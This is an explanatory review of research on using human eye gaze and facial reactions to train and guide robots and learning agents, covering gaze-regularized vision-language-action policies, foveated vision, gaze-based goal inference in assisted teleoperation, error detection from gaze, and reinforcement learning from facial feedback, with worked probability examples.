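Gaze raised the success rate most for putting a cup on a plate (39% to 64%) and least for hammering a nail (62% to 65%). Overall success improved on all 18 tasks, and luck in the trials alone would almost never produce that result. However, the paper's confidence intervals cover only the variation between trials of the same trained policy. It reports no repeated training runs, so a second run might have given a larger or smaller gain.

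The gaze-trained policy succeeded more often in changed scenes than the policy trained without gaze. But its success rate fell slightly more between familiar and changed scenes, by 16.5 points compared with 15.5.

The method also improved OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with a different architecture. OpenVLA's average success on six real tasks rose from 45.2% to 55.7%, while π0.5's rose from 51.0% to 66.0% on the same tasks.

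In LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated benchmark in which a robot must pick up a bowl from one of ten locations, gaze raised success from 57.9% to 69.6%. Participants in this test watched recorded demonstrations instead of controlling the robot, so an onlooker's gaze can help too. But the 57.9% baseline was low. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, reported 85.9% for the older model π0 without gaze after the same number of training steps. That score fell to 56.3% when they blanked out one of the model's cameras. The GazeAct simulation recorded gaze in a single view, so a more limited view of the scene may explain its low baseline.

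### Real gaze compared with other targets

An extra loss term can help by making attention less scattered, even if the target has nothing to do with where people look. To check this, Pani and colleagues trained policies on six tasks with other targets in place of real gaze:

| Attention target | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Every patch equally | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
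| Gaze predicted by a network | 67.2% |
| Real gaze | 73.5% |

The uniform and central targets made the policy worse, so the gain depends on where the target points. The central target's result also suggests a flaw in the main method, which uses that target whenever it can't transfer gaze to another camera. Leaving those images out of the gaze loss might raise success further.

Predicted gaze added 7.7 points, about 55% of the 14.0 points added by real gaze. The predictor was ready-made, so this gain required no eye tracker. Real gaze did better than predicted gaze on all six tasks, by 4 to 10 points.

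Pani and Yang found no such advantage for real gaze in simulation. Using a version of the same predictor, they raised π0's score on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.9% to 95.5%. When they then tuned the predictor on the eye movements of people watching the simulated robot, the policy scored 94.8%. Scores that high left little room for real gaze to help. Their comparison also differs from GazeAct's because the human data trained the predictor, while the policy still learned from predicted gaze maps.

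The quality of the predictor also matters. With a predictor that uses one frame at a time, the score was 86.3%, almost the same as with no gaze. The better predictor uses a short sequence of frames, which can show what the robot is about to reach for.

### How sensitive the result is to the weight

On the same six tasks, real gaze gave 73.5% success with λ = 0.001, 58.0% with λ = 0.01 and 38.0% with λ = 10. Raising the weight from the best value, 0.001, to 0.01 therefore erased the average gain. The 15.5-point drop was more than twice the difference between real and predicted gaze.

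The GazeAct paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose 0.001. If they chose it after seeing the results on these six tasks, the 14-point gain is probably too high. As a rough check, the average gain on the other 12 tasks was 8.8 points. Gaze may also just help more on the six tasks.

A more favourable explanation is that the weight came from the earlier simulation study, in which Pani and Yang tried the same three values on four groups of LIBERO tasks. The average scores were 90.8%, 82.2% and 41.6%, compared with 82.0% without gaze. In both studies the best weight was the smallest tested, so an even smaller one might work better.

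Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different research group, tested the method with real gaze in *Gaze Prompts*. They recorded 200 demonstrations of each of six tasks on another two-armed robot and trained π0 with Pani and Yang's loss. Average success over 50 trials per task rose from 26.3% to 33.3%. Success rose on four tasks but fell on the other two, and towel folding dropped from 42% to 20%. The group was comparing the loss with its own competing method and kept the loss's original weight instead of retuning it for its robot. Because the weight matters so much, this test may understate what the loss can do, but it does show that a developer can't rely on a weight chosen for another robot.

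Zhou and colleagues' own method draws a crosshair on the camera image. During training, the crosshair marks where the operator looked, and at run time it marks where a small network predicts a person would look. This raised average success to 56.0%, more than twice the score without gaze. Removing the crosshair at run time from a policy trained to stack bowls cut its success from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% achieved with the attention loss. The policy therefore seems to benefit from seeing the predicted gaze while it acts.

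The crosshair may help because people look ahead. When the robot had to catch a rolling ball, operators looked near the interception point almost a second before moving the arm. Marking the ball's current position gave 12% success, no better than the 14% without a mark. Marking a simple forecast of the ball's position gave 38%, and marking predicted gaze gave 52%. The last two confidence intervals overlap, so gaze may be no better than the forecast. Zhou and colleagues also trained each policy only once.

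### Robots that see sharply only where they look

Gaze can also reduce how much image data a robot has to process. Human vision is sharp only in a small central region, the fovea, and engineers call an image with the same property foveated. In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built GIAVA, a robot with two working arms and a third arm that carries a camera. An operator wearing a virtual reality headset controls all three arms. The camera follows the operator's head, and the headset also records gaze.

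GIAVA's policy learns to predict gaze as well as movements. It divides the camera image into 20 patches, with small ones near the predicted gaze point and larger ones towards the edges. A grid with the same fine detail everywhere needs 324 patches. This method, called foveation, cut computation in the vision encoder, the part of the network that processes the image, by 94%. For batches of 64, a training step took 124 milliseconds instead of 833, and producing a sequence of movements took 106 milliseconds instead of 335.

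These savings come from using fewer patches, which doesn't require gaze. A uniform grid of 20 large patches was just as fast. Gaze is useful if it lets the policy keep the detail it needs, and success rates are the test of that. Averaged over six simulated tasks, they were:

| Policy | New encoder, plain scene | New encoder, with clutter | Pretrained encoder, plain scene | Pretrained encoder, with clutter |
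|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324 uniform patches | 45.5% | 30.0% | 69.5% | 45.3% |
| 20 uniform patches | 52.2% | 37.3% | 66.3% | 36.0% |
| 20 foveated patches, separate gaze network | 67.7% | 49.0% | 73.8% | 50.5% |
| 20 foveated patches, gaze predicted with the movements | 51.0% | 48.0% | 62.7% | 50.2% |

In plain scenes, the best foveated policy led the fine uniform grid by 22 points when the encoder had not been pretrained and by 4 points when it had. In cluttered scenes, pretraining cut the lead from 19 points to 5. Pretraining on only 60,000 images therefore removed most of foveation's advantage in accuracy, though not its savings in computation. Chuang and colleagues pretrained their own encoders because standard ones expect a uniform grid, and they acknowledge that the uniform policies might improve with a standard encoder.

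The evidence that foveation makes a policy robust to clutter is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. With pretraining, clutter lowered the score of the fine uniform grid by 24 points and that of the best foveated policy by 23. The score of the policy that predicted gaze together with its movements fell by only about 13 points, but it was lower without clutter. On the real robot, the foveated policy scored 56% against 48% when dropping a ball through a hoop in a cluttered scene, but 14% against 18% when inserting a toothbrush into a small hole. With 50 trials each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

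Pani and Yang tried a simpler kind of foveation with π0, a much larger pretrained model. They blurred or shrank the parts of the image away from the predicted gaze point and left the rest of the system unchanged. The success rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 85.9% to 78.5%. They suspect that the policy needed the context in the outer part of the image, such as the edges of the table.

Foveated vision, which is sharpest at the centre of the view, may not require human gaze data. *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed stereo camera and computes what two eyes would see if they turned towards a chosen object. The system learns where to look through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the resulting view lets the arm policy predict the demonstrator's movements more accurately. It learned on its own to look at an object until just after grasping it, much as people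 do. Across seven real tasks it succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for a version without the sharp central region. In cluttered scenes it grasped the first object in 56 of 75 trials, compared with 35 for a policy with extra cameras on the wrists. It completed the whole task in only 17 of those trials, compared with 8 for the other policy. The researchers trained a new policy for each task on top of a pretrained image encoder, so these results don't show how the method would work with a large vision-language-action model.

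### Fewer demonstrations

Gaze might also reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck* (Takizawa, Karino and colleagues, 2025) describes GazeBot, a system that predicts a gaze point, cuts out a 20-centimetre cube of the scene around it and plans its movements relative to that point. The researchers trained GazeBot on about 100 demonstrations per task, with the objects always inside a marked area, then tested it with objects outside that area or with the arms starting from new positions.

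In the unfamiliar positions, GazeBot put a pen in a cup in 10 of 12 trials, while ACT, a widely used imitation method that doesn't use gaze, never succeeded. GazeBot opened a bottle in 75% of trials and ACT in 25%. In simulation, GazeBot stacked boxes in 75% of trials and ACT in 15%. GazeBot's lead was smaller in familiar positions, such as 75% to 67% on the pen task. A robot that can handle new positions needs fewer demonstrations to learn to work across a whole table.

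GazeBot's result depends on more than gaze. An older method called DAA also uses gaze, but it crops a flat image around the gaze point and did worse than ACT overall. When the researchers replaced GazeBot's three-dimensional cube with a flat crop, success with the pen in unfamiliar positions fell from 83% to 42%. They didn't test GazeBot with only gaze removed, so gaze's own contribution is unknown.

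### What it costs to collect gaze

The GazeAct team used a research eye tracker, the Tobii Pro Spectrum, and calibrated it on five screen points before each participant's daily shift. An electrical trigger started the tracker and the robot's log together, and synchronised clocks allowed the team to match each gaze sample to a camera frame. The team also had to photograph a chessboard to work out every camera's position, because the transfer between views depends on those positions.

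A headset can be simpler if operators already wear one to control the robot. Chuang and colleagues replaced their Meta Quest 3 with a Quest Pro, which has built-in eye tracking. Video takes time to reach the headset, so they numbered each image and sent that number back with the gaze reading. Zhou and colleagues used a Pico 4 Enterprise headset and wrote software that traces each gaze direction back to a point in the robot's original image. Their 1,200 demonstrations took about 6.4 hours of robot operation. Pani and colleagues prefer a screen because they consider headsets intrusive and prone to losing calibration.

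Large robot datasets such as DROID and BridgeData V2 contain no gaze data, and it is too late to record where their operators looked. Developers can track the eyes of people watching the recordings, as the GazeAct team did for its simulation test, or use a gaze predictor, which needs no new equipment. Methods that need gaze at run time, such as GazeBot, also depend on a predictor, and Takizawa and colleagues list the need for operators' gaze data on each task as a limitation.

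## Can gaze show a robot what a person wants?

In most of the experiments so far, gaze helped train a policy. A robot can also use gaze while it works, as evidence of what the person wants. This is most useful in shared control, where a person steers a robot with a joystick and software adds its own movements. The software has to predict the person's goal before it can help them reach it, and most systems predict it from the joystick alone.

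Gaze provides evidence of what a person wants because people usually look at an object before they reach for it. *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022) reports a finding by the vision scientist Mary Hayhoe that people making sandwiches looked at the target in 87% of their reaches. The eyes usually reach an object before the hand starts moving and move to the next one before the hand arrives. People seldom fix their gaze on things unrelated to the task.

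People look at things differently when they work through a robot arm than when they use their own hands. In *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation* (Aronson, Santini and colleagues, 2018), 24 able-bodied people used a joystick to pick up bites of food with a fork held by a robot arm. In 76% of trials, participants glanced at the food before they first moved the arm. But only about 14% of their joystick movements came within a second after a glance at the plate. While they lined up the fork, they often looked back and forth between it and the food. These figures come from only 36% of the trials, because the team discarded the rest for poor gaze data.

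### Working out a goal from fixations

A robot can turn fixations into a prediction with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each goal by how likely the fixation would be if the person had that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(goal | fixation) ∝ P(fixation | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose a mug, a bowl and a jar stand on a table, and the person wants the mug. With invented numbers, assume that 40% of a person's fixations land on the object they want, 40% on the robot's gripper and 10% on each of the other two objects. The robot starts with equal odds and sees four fixations:

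| Fixation | Mug | Bowl | Jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Gripper | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Mug | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Bowl | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Mug | 76% | 19% | 5% |

The single glance at the bowl cancels the evidence from the first look at the mug. If the person had looked at the bowl twice and the mug once, perhaps to avoid knocking the bowl over, the robot would have estimated a 76% chance that they wanted the bowl.

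In this example, looking at the gripper doesn't change the estimate, because people look at it equally often whatever they want. But the estimate can change if the software mistakes the gripper for an object behind it. If the gripper hovers over the bowl and the software labels the first fixation "bowl", the mug and bowl end up equally likely, at 48% each.

*Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, by Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni, uses a simple version of this calculation as a baseline. It makes each goal's probability proportional to exp(n), where n is the number of fixations on that object. This is equivalent to assuming that people look at an object about 2.7 times as often when they want it, instead of the four times in the example. The four fixations above would then give the mug a 67% probability.

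Both versions treat every fixation as independent evidence. Someone who looks back and forth between the gripper and an object is probably checking one thing several times, so the calculation can become too confident.

### Tests on recordings

*HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018) provides recordings that researchers can use to test such predictions. Each of 24 people completed 20 trials, using a joystick to place a fork held by a robot arm above one of three marshmallows. The arm can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, but the joystick controls only two of these six movements at a time, so participants pressed a button to change which ones it controlled. Glasses with a camera for each eye recorded their gaze. The robot's help ranged from none to full control of the arm.

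Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni used the 64 trials in which participants succeeded without help. They compared the joystick and the fixation count with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person moves between a few unseen states, each with its own typical fixations. They trained one model for each marshmallow and checked which best explained the sequence of fixations. Unlike the count, this method uses the order of fixations and includes fixations on the robot.

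| Source of the prediction | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Chance | 33% |
| Joystick | 53.1% |
| Number of fixations on each marshmallow | 57.8% |
| Sequence of fixations | 67.1% |
| Sequence of fixations, tested on new people | 59.4% |

The sequence model led the joystick by about nine trials out of 64, and by only four when tested on new people, which is weak evidence that gaze predicts goals better than a joystick. Gaze did seem to identify the goal sooner. The sequence model settled on the correct goal after a median of 9% of the trial, compared with 45% for the joystick, although the joystick figure comes from only nine trials.

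Only 16% of all fixations were on a marshmallow, and in six trials the participant never looked at one. In those trials, the fixation count gave all three goals equal probability, which reflects the lack of evidence, but the sequence model gave the correct goal a probability near zero.

### Steering with help from gaze

Aronson and Admoni tested gaze during live control of a robot arm. They first worked out when it should help. If two cups are straight ahead, the arm should move forward whichever one the person wants. Once the arm is close, the person pushes the joystick towards one cup, which reveals the goal. Gaze is useful only in between, when the best movement depends on the goal but the joystick input doesn't yet reveal it.

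They also proved that the joystick is often enough if the person is free to give any command. The proof assumes that people choose commands with a probability that rises exponentially with their value. With two possible goals, and once mistakes are costly enough, the expected loss from relying on the joystick is at most

R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (N − 1)),

where N is the number of possible commands, and R_min and R_max are the costs of the mildest and worst mistakes. With five commands and costs of 5 and 10, the limit is about 0.26. A joystick that controls two movements at a time breaks the assumption, because the most useful command available may be the same for both cups.

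Twelve people then controlled a laboratory robot from home over a video link and used it to grasp one of two cups. The robot estimated the probability that each cup was the goal from the joystick, from gaze or from both. To combine them, it multiplied the two probabilities for each cup and rescaled the results to sum to 100%. For example, if a cup's probability is 90% from gaze and 30% from the joystick, the combined probability is 79%. The robot then chose the movement with the highest average value across the two goals, weighted by their probabilities, and added it to the person's command.

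Across all trials, adding gaze to the joystick made no significant difference. Gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds in 21 of the 47 trials that combined the two, later in 9 and never in 17. The trials with an early prediction were shorter than those with the joystick alone, and participants used the joystick less. The robot also began helping with sideways movement sooner, which is where gaze should matter according to the theory. However, the researchers didn't control who looked early, and people who look early may also be better at the task.

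Trials were slowest when the robot relied on gaze alone. In 33 of the 95 trials that used gaze, participants never looked at either cup. A wrong prediction was worse than no prediction. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved towards it. The person then watched the arm and that cup to avoid a collision, which strengthened the wrong prediction. One participant compared the experience to holding "a slimy eel". Some people gave up and switched to the robot's goal.

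Eight of the 12 participants didn't notice that any version of the system responded to their gaze, so most of the gaze was probably natural.

### Choosing an object by looking at it

Systems that treat every look as a command face the Midas touch problem, in which a casual glance counts as a choice. *Gaze2Act* avoids this by reading gaze only when the user says a keyword, which makes looking a deliberate way of pointing. The system then works as follows:

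1. Glasses record the user's view and gaze point, and software outlines the object at that point.
2. An image-recognition network compares this object with those in the robot's camera view and picks the most similar one. If the task depends on a particular part, such as a hammer's handle, it also finds the matching point on the object.
3. The software draws an outline around the object on the robot's camera image, and adds a bright spot if the part matters.
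4. It also sends the object's position and appearance directly to the part of the vision-language-action model that produces movements.

The software tracks the object until the user says the keyword again, so the user can look elsewhere. The researchers needed no eye tracking for training because they marked the targets on recorded demonstrations.

The researchers tested the system on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, running 50 trials of each of 15 tasks. The comparison systems used the same underlying model, GR00T N1.5, and received specific descriptions such as "the croissant". RoboGround and ControlVLA also used software that finds the described object in the image.

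| Tasks | Words only | RoboGround | ControlVLA | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing objects (10 tasks) | 24.2% | 44.6% | 46.4% | 89.0% |
| Choosing a part of an object (5 tasks) | 21.2% | 29.6% | 31.6% | 72.4% |
| All tasks | 23.2% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 83.5% |

Gaze had the largest advantage when words were hard to match to the image. *Gaze2Act* handed over the right piece of bread in 96% of trials, compared with 32% for both RoboGround and ControlVLA. With a transparent bottle, which software struggles to detect, it succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 28% for the better of the other two. When the cups had distinctive patterns, naming worked just as well as gaze, with RoboGround succeeding in 94% of trials and *Gaze2Act* in 92%.

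These results show that the robot benefits from knowing exactly which object the user means. They don't show that gaze is the best way to tell it, because the researchers didn't compare gaze with alternatives such as tapping a screen. Success also depended on how the model received the user's choice. When putting bread in a bowl, the model succeeded in 17 of 60 trials without gaze, 34 with only the drawn outline, 40 with only the direct signal and 55 with both.

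Changing the target partway through a movement was much harder. When the user switched to another cup, *Gaze2Act* succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 for RoboGround and 5 for ControlVLA.

### When gaze shows that something has gone wrong

Gaze can also reveal that the robot has misunderstood the person. In *Eye Gaze for Assistive Manipulation*, Aronson and Admoni (2020) proposed that a robot could avoid risky movements by detecting from gaze when the user thinks something is wrong.

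In *Leveraging gaze for potential error prediction in AI-support systems*, Severitt, Castner and colleagues (2023) could tell from eye movements alone, with 86–90% accuracy, when users intended to stop a simulated robot arm in virtual reality before a possible collision. A detector this accurate could still produce many false alarms. If 5% of a robot's movements were errors and the detector were right 90% of the time for good and bad movements alike, about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

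Severitt, Lenhart and colleagues (2024), in *Communication breakdown*, measured how people's gaze changed after correct and incorrect feedback from an AI assistant for a simulated arm. Gaze reacted within 300 milliseconds when the assistant highlighted the user's input, but took up to a second when it didn't. A robot that shows which object it has chosen could therefore detect a mistake sooner. Gaze varied so much between people that the researchers had difficulty building one error predictor for everyone, and they suggested models that adapt to each user.

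In a later paper, *A Real-Time Error Prevention System for Gaze-Based Interaction in Virtual Reality*, Severitt, Castner and colleagues (2026) trained a network only on correct selections. It learned to reproduce the speed of the eyes from about 200 milliseconds before each selection to 200 milliseconds after it. The network reproduces unfamiliar patterns less accurately, so the system treats a large reproduction error as a sign that the person didn't mean to select the object. The researchers set the cut-off so that 95% of the correct selections in the training data would pass.

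One study recruited 41 people for a game in which players had to find and select the letter C among Os, and analysed data from 37 of them. The system cut wrong selections by up to 95% when players selected a letter by holding their gaze on it, or by pointing both their eyes and head at it. Results were less consistent when players confirmed their choice with a nod, and they varied between people. The game always had a single right answer, so a wrong selection was easy to define. A person steering a real robot arm may change their mind, and their gaze could then look like a reaction to an error.

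### Looking at something without wanting it

People look at objects they want, but also at obstacles, things that surprise them and a cup that is about to fall. Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni conclude that gaze shows that an object matters to the task but not why it matters. A robot that treats every look as a sign of desire could move towards something the person is worried about.

Knowing more about the scene can partly correct this. In the earlier example, two looks at the bowl and one at the mug gave the bowl a 76% probability. If the robot knows that the bowl stands between the gripper and the mug, it might expect someone who wants the mug to look at the bowl 25% of the time and at the mug 25% of the time. The same looks then give the bowl 49% and the mug 48%. The robot has to learn the bowl's position relative to the gripper and the mug from its map of the table and its planned path,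 because the gaze data are identical in both cases.

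## Can an agent learn a task from an observer's face?

Gaze shows what a person is attending to, and a face may show whether they like what they see. A frown at the bowl would suggest that the person is worried the robot will hit it. An agent that learns from faces needs a way to turn a frown into a number, and early systems did this in very different ways.

### Early systems

In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), the agent treats the user's face as part of what it observes. It had to choose a grip for an object on a screen and then move towards the object. When it chose wrongly, the user pressed a button that gave a reward of −5 and sent the agent back to the start. Ten times a second, the agent received the positions of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, but it received no information about the grip or the object. Moving forward while the user looked displeased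 usually led to a −5, and moving forward after a smile usually didn't, so the agent learned to keep switching grips until the user looked pleased.

In a test with five grips and a new object in each of 15 rounds, the user pressed the button an average of 137 times with the face-reading agent and 624 times with an agent that had information only about the grip and object. The second agent identified objects only by a label, so nothing it learned about one object applied to the next. The face-reading agent still needed about nine presses per object. If each press marked one wrong attempt, an agent that remembered which grips it had tried would need at most four. In the simplest settings, the agent without the face did better. All the data came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers asked to be as expressive as possible.

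*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) used a fixed table to convert emotions into feedback. It builds on TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action and picks the action with the best prediction. The DQN-TAMER agent adds this prediction to an ordinary estimate of future reward from the task. The weight on the person's feedback shrinks by 0.01% at every step, halving after about 6,900 steps, so the person guides early exploration and the task's own reward determines the final behaviour.

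Their main experiments used a program in place of a person. Only one demonstration, with a small wheeled robot in a physical maze, used a real face. Software sorted the user's expression into one of eight categories. A happy face counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The software got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The researchers reported that the robot learned the maze anyway, but they showed this with a video rather than scores. Random errors at that rate reduce the average feedback for a good action from 1 to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, which is still positive. The rule that assigns a reward to each expression is a bigger risk. If people smile when the robot fails, the feedback is wrong every time, and more of it doesn't help.

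Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, used smiles to encourage exploration. Five people drove a simulated car through a maze for about 11 minutes each, with no instruction except to explore, while a webcam filmed them. The researchers trained a network to predict from the view ahead how likely the driver was to smile, then combined it with a driving policy trained by behavioural cloning. The system scored each of five steering angles by adding six times the predicted smile probability to the policy's probability, and the car took the angle with the highest score. For example, if the policy gives 0.7 to straight ahead and 0.2 to a left turn, and the predicted smile probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the scores are 1.3 and 1.4, so the car turns left.

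With the smile bonus, the car drove for an average of 80 seconds before a collision, compared with 53 seconds without it, and covered 46% more ground per drive. Ground covered per second fell slightly, from 13.8 to 13.3 square metres, so the whole gain came from crashing less often. A bonus modelled on the body's fight-or-flight response kept the car going for 88 seconds, but it covered less ground. The researchers didn't test a bonus trained on shuffled smile recordings, so it's unclear how much the smiles themselves mattered. The smiles were also reactions to the driver's own trip, not to the agent's driving.

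The largest of these studies took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) asked 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 to train a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario, using one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Cameras filmed their faces, but only the key presses trained the agent. Using data from 498 of the visitors, the researchers trained a network to predict whether each key press was positive or negative from two seconds of video around it. They always tested the network on people whose videos it had not trained on.

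The researchers falsely told some visitors that happy and sad faces would also train the agent. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that compared their agent with the ones their relatives or friends were training in the same room.

| Told to use their faces | Leaderboard | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 66% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | 78% |

Random guessing scored 50% or 51% in each group.

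The researchers then replayed the recorded sessions, replacing each key press with the network's prediction. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, the agent reached a game score of about 10, compared with about 20 when it learned from the real key presses reduced to good or bad. In the other three groups, it did only slightly better than with random feedback. Both scores are low, because finishing a single level earns 100 points. The replay was also easier than live use, because the key presses showed when the person was giving feedback, and a live system would have to find those moments itself.

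In all four groups, performance rose at first and then fell, as trainers moved on to teaching behaviour that earned no points, such as picking up mushrooms. Agents that learned from the original key presses, which TAMER weights and adds together, later recovered, but agents that learned only from "good" or "bad" did not. Li and colleagues therefore suggest using the face to predict how strong the feedback is, as well as whether it is positive or negative.

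### Posed and spontaneous faces

Veeriah and colleagues told their user to express pleasure or displeasure, and Li and colleagues told two of their four groups to do so. According to Cui and colleagues, Arakawa and colleagues also told participants to teach with their faces. A smile made at the experimenter's request is explicit feedback, much like a button press.

Posing facial expressions takes effort, although the main reason to use faces as feedback was to save effort. Li and colleagues wanted an alternative to key presses because people give a lot of feedback early in training and very little later. But they skipped the practice round in their study because they worried that visitors would tire of making expressions.

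Posing also makes faces easier to read. Visitors instructed to use their faces moved their mouths more, and the network was four or five percentage points more accurate for them. These results therefore overstate how well software could read someone who is simply watching. The 66% accuracy for visitors with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard is closer to that case, but even those visitors were deliberately judging the agent with the keys.

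The leaderboard raised accuracy by seven or eight points, more than the instruction did. People may show more on their faces when they care about the result, and a researcher can arrange that without asking them to act or teach.

Spontaneous reactions can also become posed over time, because a person who notices that an agent responds to their reactions can start to frown on purpose. Users of the assistive robot in *Control Without Control* (2026) were not told that it adapted to them, but they noticed, and one said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions".

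### How EMPATHIC collected reactions

Cui and colleagues believed their system, EMPATHIC, was the first attempt to learn from people who had not been told to teach or react. Their 17 observers, mostly computer science students, had a financial stake in a game called Robotaxi.

A taxi moves around an 8 × 8 grid with two passengers, two roadblocks and two parked cars. The reward is +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock, −5 for hitting a parked car and 0 for any other step. An object disappears when the taxi reaches it, and another of the same kind appears elsewhere two steps later.

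Each observer first drove the taxi to learn the game. They then received $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and gained or lost chips according to the taxi's score. At the end they exchanged the chips for a gift card. Observers chose which taxi to lease, but the taxis differed only in appearance. The researchers hoped that choosing a vehicle and handling real chips would make people care more and react more.

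The taxi was designed to play badly. It picked one kind of object at random and headed for it, as if that kind were worth +6. It chose again after each pickup, and at any other step it had a 10% chance of choosing again. It therefore looked purposeful, but often pursued the wrong kind of object and sometimes changed course without warning.

Before building a model, six of the researchers tested whether people could infer the order of the three rewards from the recordings. Each watched one shortened session from every observer, with the observer's face shown alongside and coloured masks hiding the objects, and then guessed the order. The researchers scored each guess with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for random guesses.

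The judges averaged 0.21, meaning they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the six scored above zero, but only one, with a score of 0.57, clearly beat chance after a correction for testing six people. That judge's success suggests that the faces contain usable information, though the other five results suggest it is hard to see, even for people who know the game and are looking for it.

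Two of the researchers also marked seven kinds of gesture in the videos: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Smiles were common but had no strong link with good or bad events. Frowns tended to come about a second and a half after bad events, and nods about as long after good ones. *DQN-TAMER* uses a fixed table that counts every happy face as +1, which would have produced mostly noise here. Reactions to roadblocks and parked cars looked very similar, so a single gesture rarely showed whether the taxi had lost $1 or $5.

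### From a face to a reward

For each event, the network receives 13 slices of action units and head movement. One layer compresses the 455 action-unit numbers into 64, and another compresses the 702 head-movement numbers into 32. Further layers of 128, 128, 64 and 8 units use these to produce a probability for each of −5, −1 and +6.

Training minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = −log p(true reward) − λ₁ · log p(true sign) + λ₂ · ‖a − o‖

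- The first part is the usual penalty for giving the true reward a low probability.
- The second part groups −5 and −1 together as "bad" and penalises the network for getting good and bad the wrong way round. The best weight the researchers found for it, λ₁, was 2.
- The third part asks the network to reproduce the hand-marked labels. Here a holds the labels and o the network's predictions of them. There are ten labels per slice, the seven gestures plus whether the reaction looked positive, negative or neutral. The weight λ₂ was 1.

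Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and the network gives the correct reward, −5, a probability of only 0.2. The probability of "bad" is the sum of the probabilities of the two negative rewards. If the network gives 0.7 to −1 (a roadblock) and 0.1 to +6 (a passenger), the first two parts of the loss add up to 1.61 + 2 × 0.105 = 1.82, using natural logarithms. If it gives 0.1 to −1 and 0.7 to +6, they add up to 1.61 + 2 × 1.204 = 4.02. The sum is therefore more than twice as large when the network mostly confuses the car with a passenger as when it mostly confuses it with a roadblock.

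A larger network that took the raw video as input did no better than always predicting the overall frequency of each reward. The researchers suspect that they had too little data and didn't tune the network enough.

The researchers also tried to predict other quantities, including the advantage of each action, whether it was the best one available, and how surprising it was. None of the networks trained to do this did better than always predicting the average. The researchers think this is because consecutive steps have almost identical face recordings but different correct answers. Rewards are easier to predict because the taxi usually takes several uneventful steps between them. It is still unclear whether spontaneous facial reactions follow advantage, as deliberate ratings seem to.

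### Working out what each object is worth

The learning agent starts with the knowledge that one kind of object is worth −5, one −1 and one +6. It has to work out which is which. There are six possible orders, and after each event the agent updates the probability of each one:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

Here m is an order, q is the kind of object the taxi hit, and x is the recorded reaction. Order m assigns a reward to each kind of object, and the agent uses the reaction mapping's probability for q's reward as P(q | x, m).

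Call the objects A, B and C, and suppose all six orders are equally likely at first. The taxi hits A, and the mapping outputs 0.5 for −5, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for +6. The taxi then hits B, and the mapping outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. For each order, the agent multiplies the two matching numbers:

| A | B | C | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 13% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 47% |
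| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 4% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 28% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 3% |
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.75, so the most likely order has a probability of 0.35 / 0.75, or about 47%. The agent then assumes this order is correct and drives toward B. The probability that C is worth +6 has also fallen from 33% to 17%, even though the agent has never hit C.

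This calculation makes several assumptions. Like the fixation count, it treats each reaction as independent evidence once the order is fixed, so a frown that appears in the recordings of two events counts twice.

The researchers' proof also assumes that a reaction gives no information about the order unless the event is known. They justify this by noting that the person sees the reward. But the mapping's outputs partly reflect how common each reward was in training. If half of the training events had been passengers, the mapping would favor +6, and the agent would need to divide each output by the frequency of its reward to correct for this. The Robotaxi recordings probably needed little correction, because the taxi chose its targets at random.

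An observer's misleading expressions can cause a different problem. Suppose someone smiles at everything and the mapping outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 after every event. If the taxi has hit each kind of object equally often, all six orders stay equally likely. If it has hit A three times and B and C once each, the calculation gives a 91% probability that A is worth +6. The agent would then head for A, hit it more often and become still more confident.

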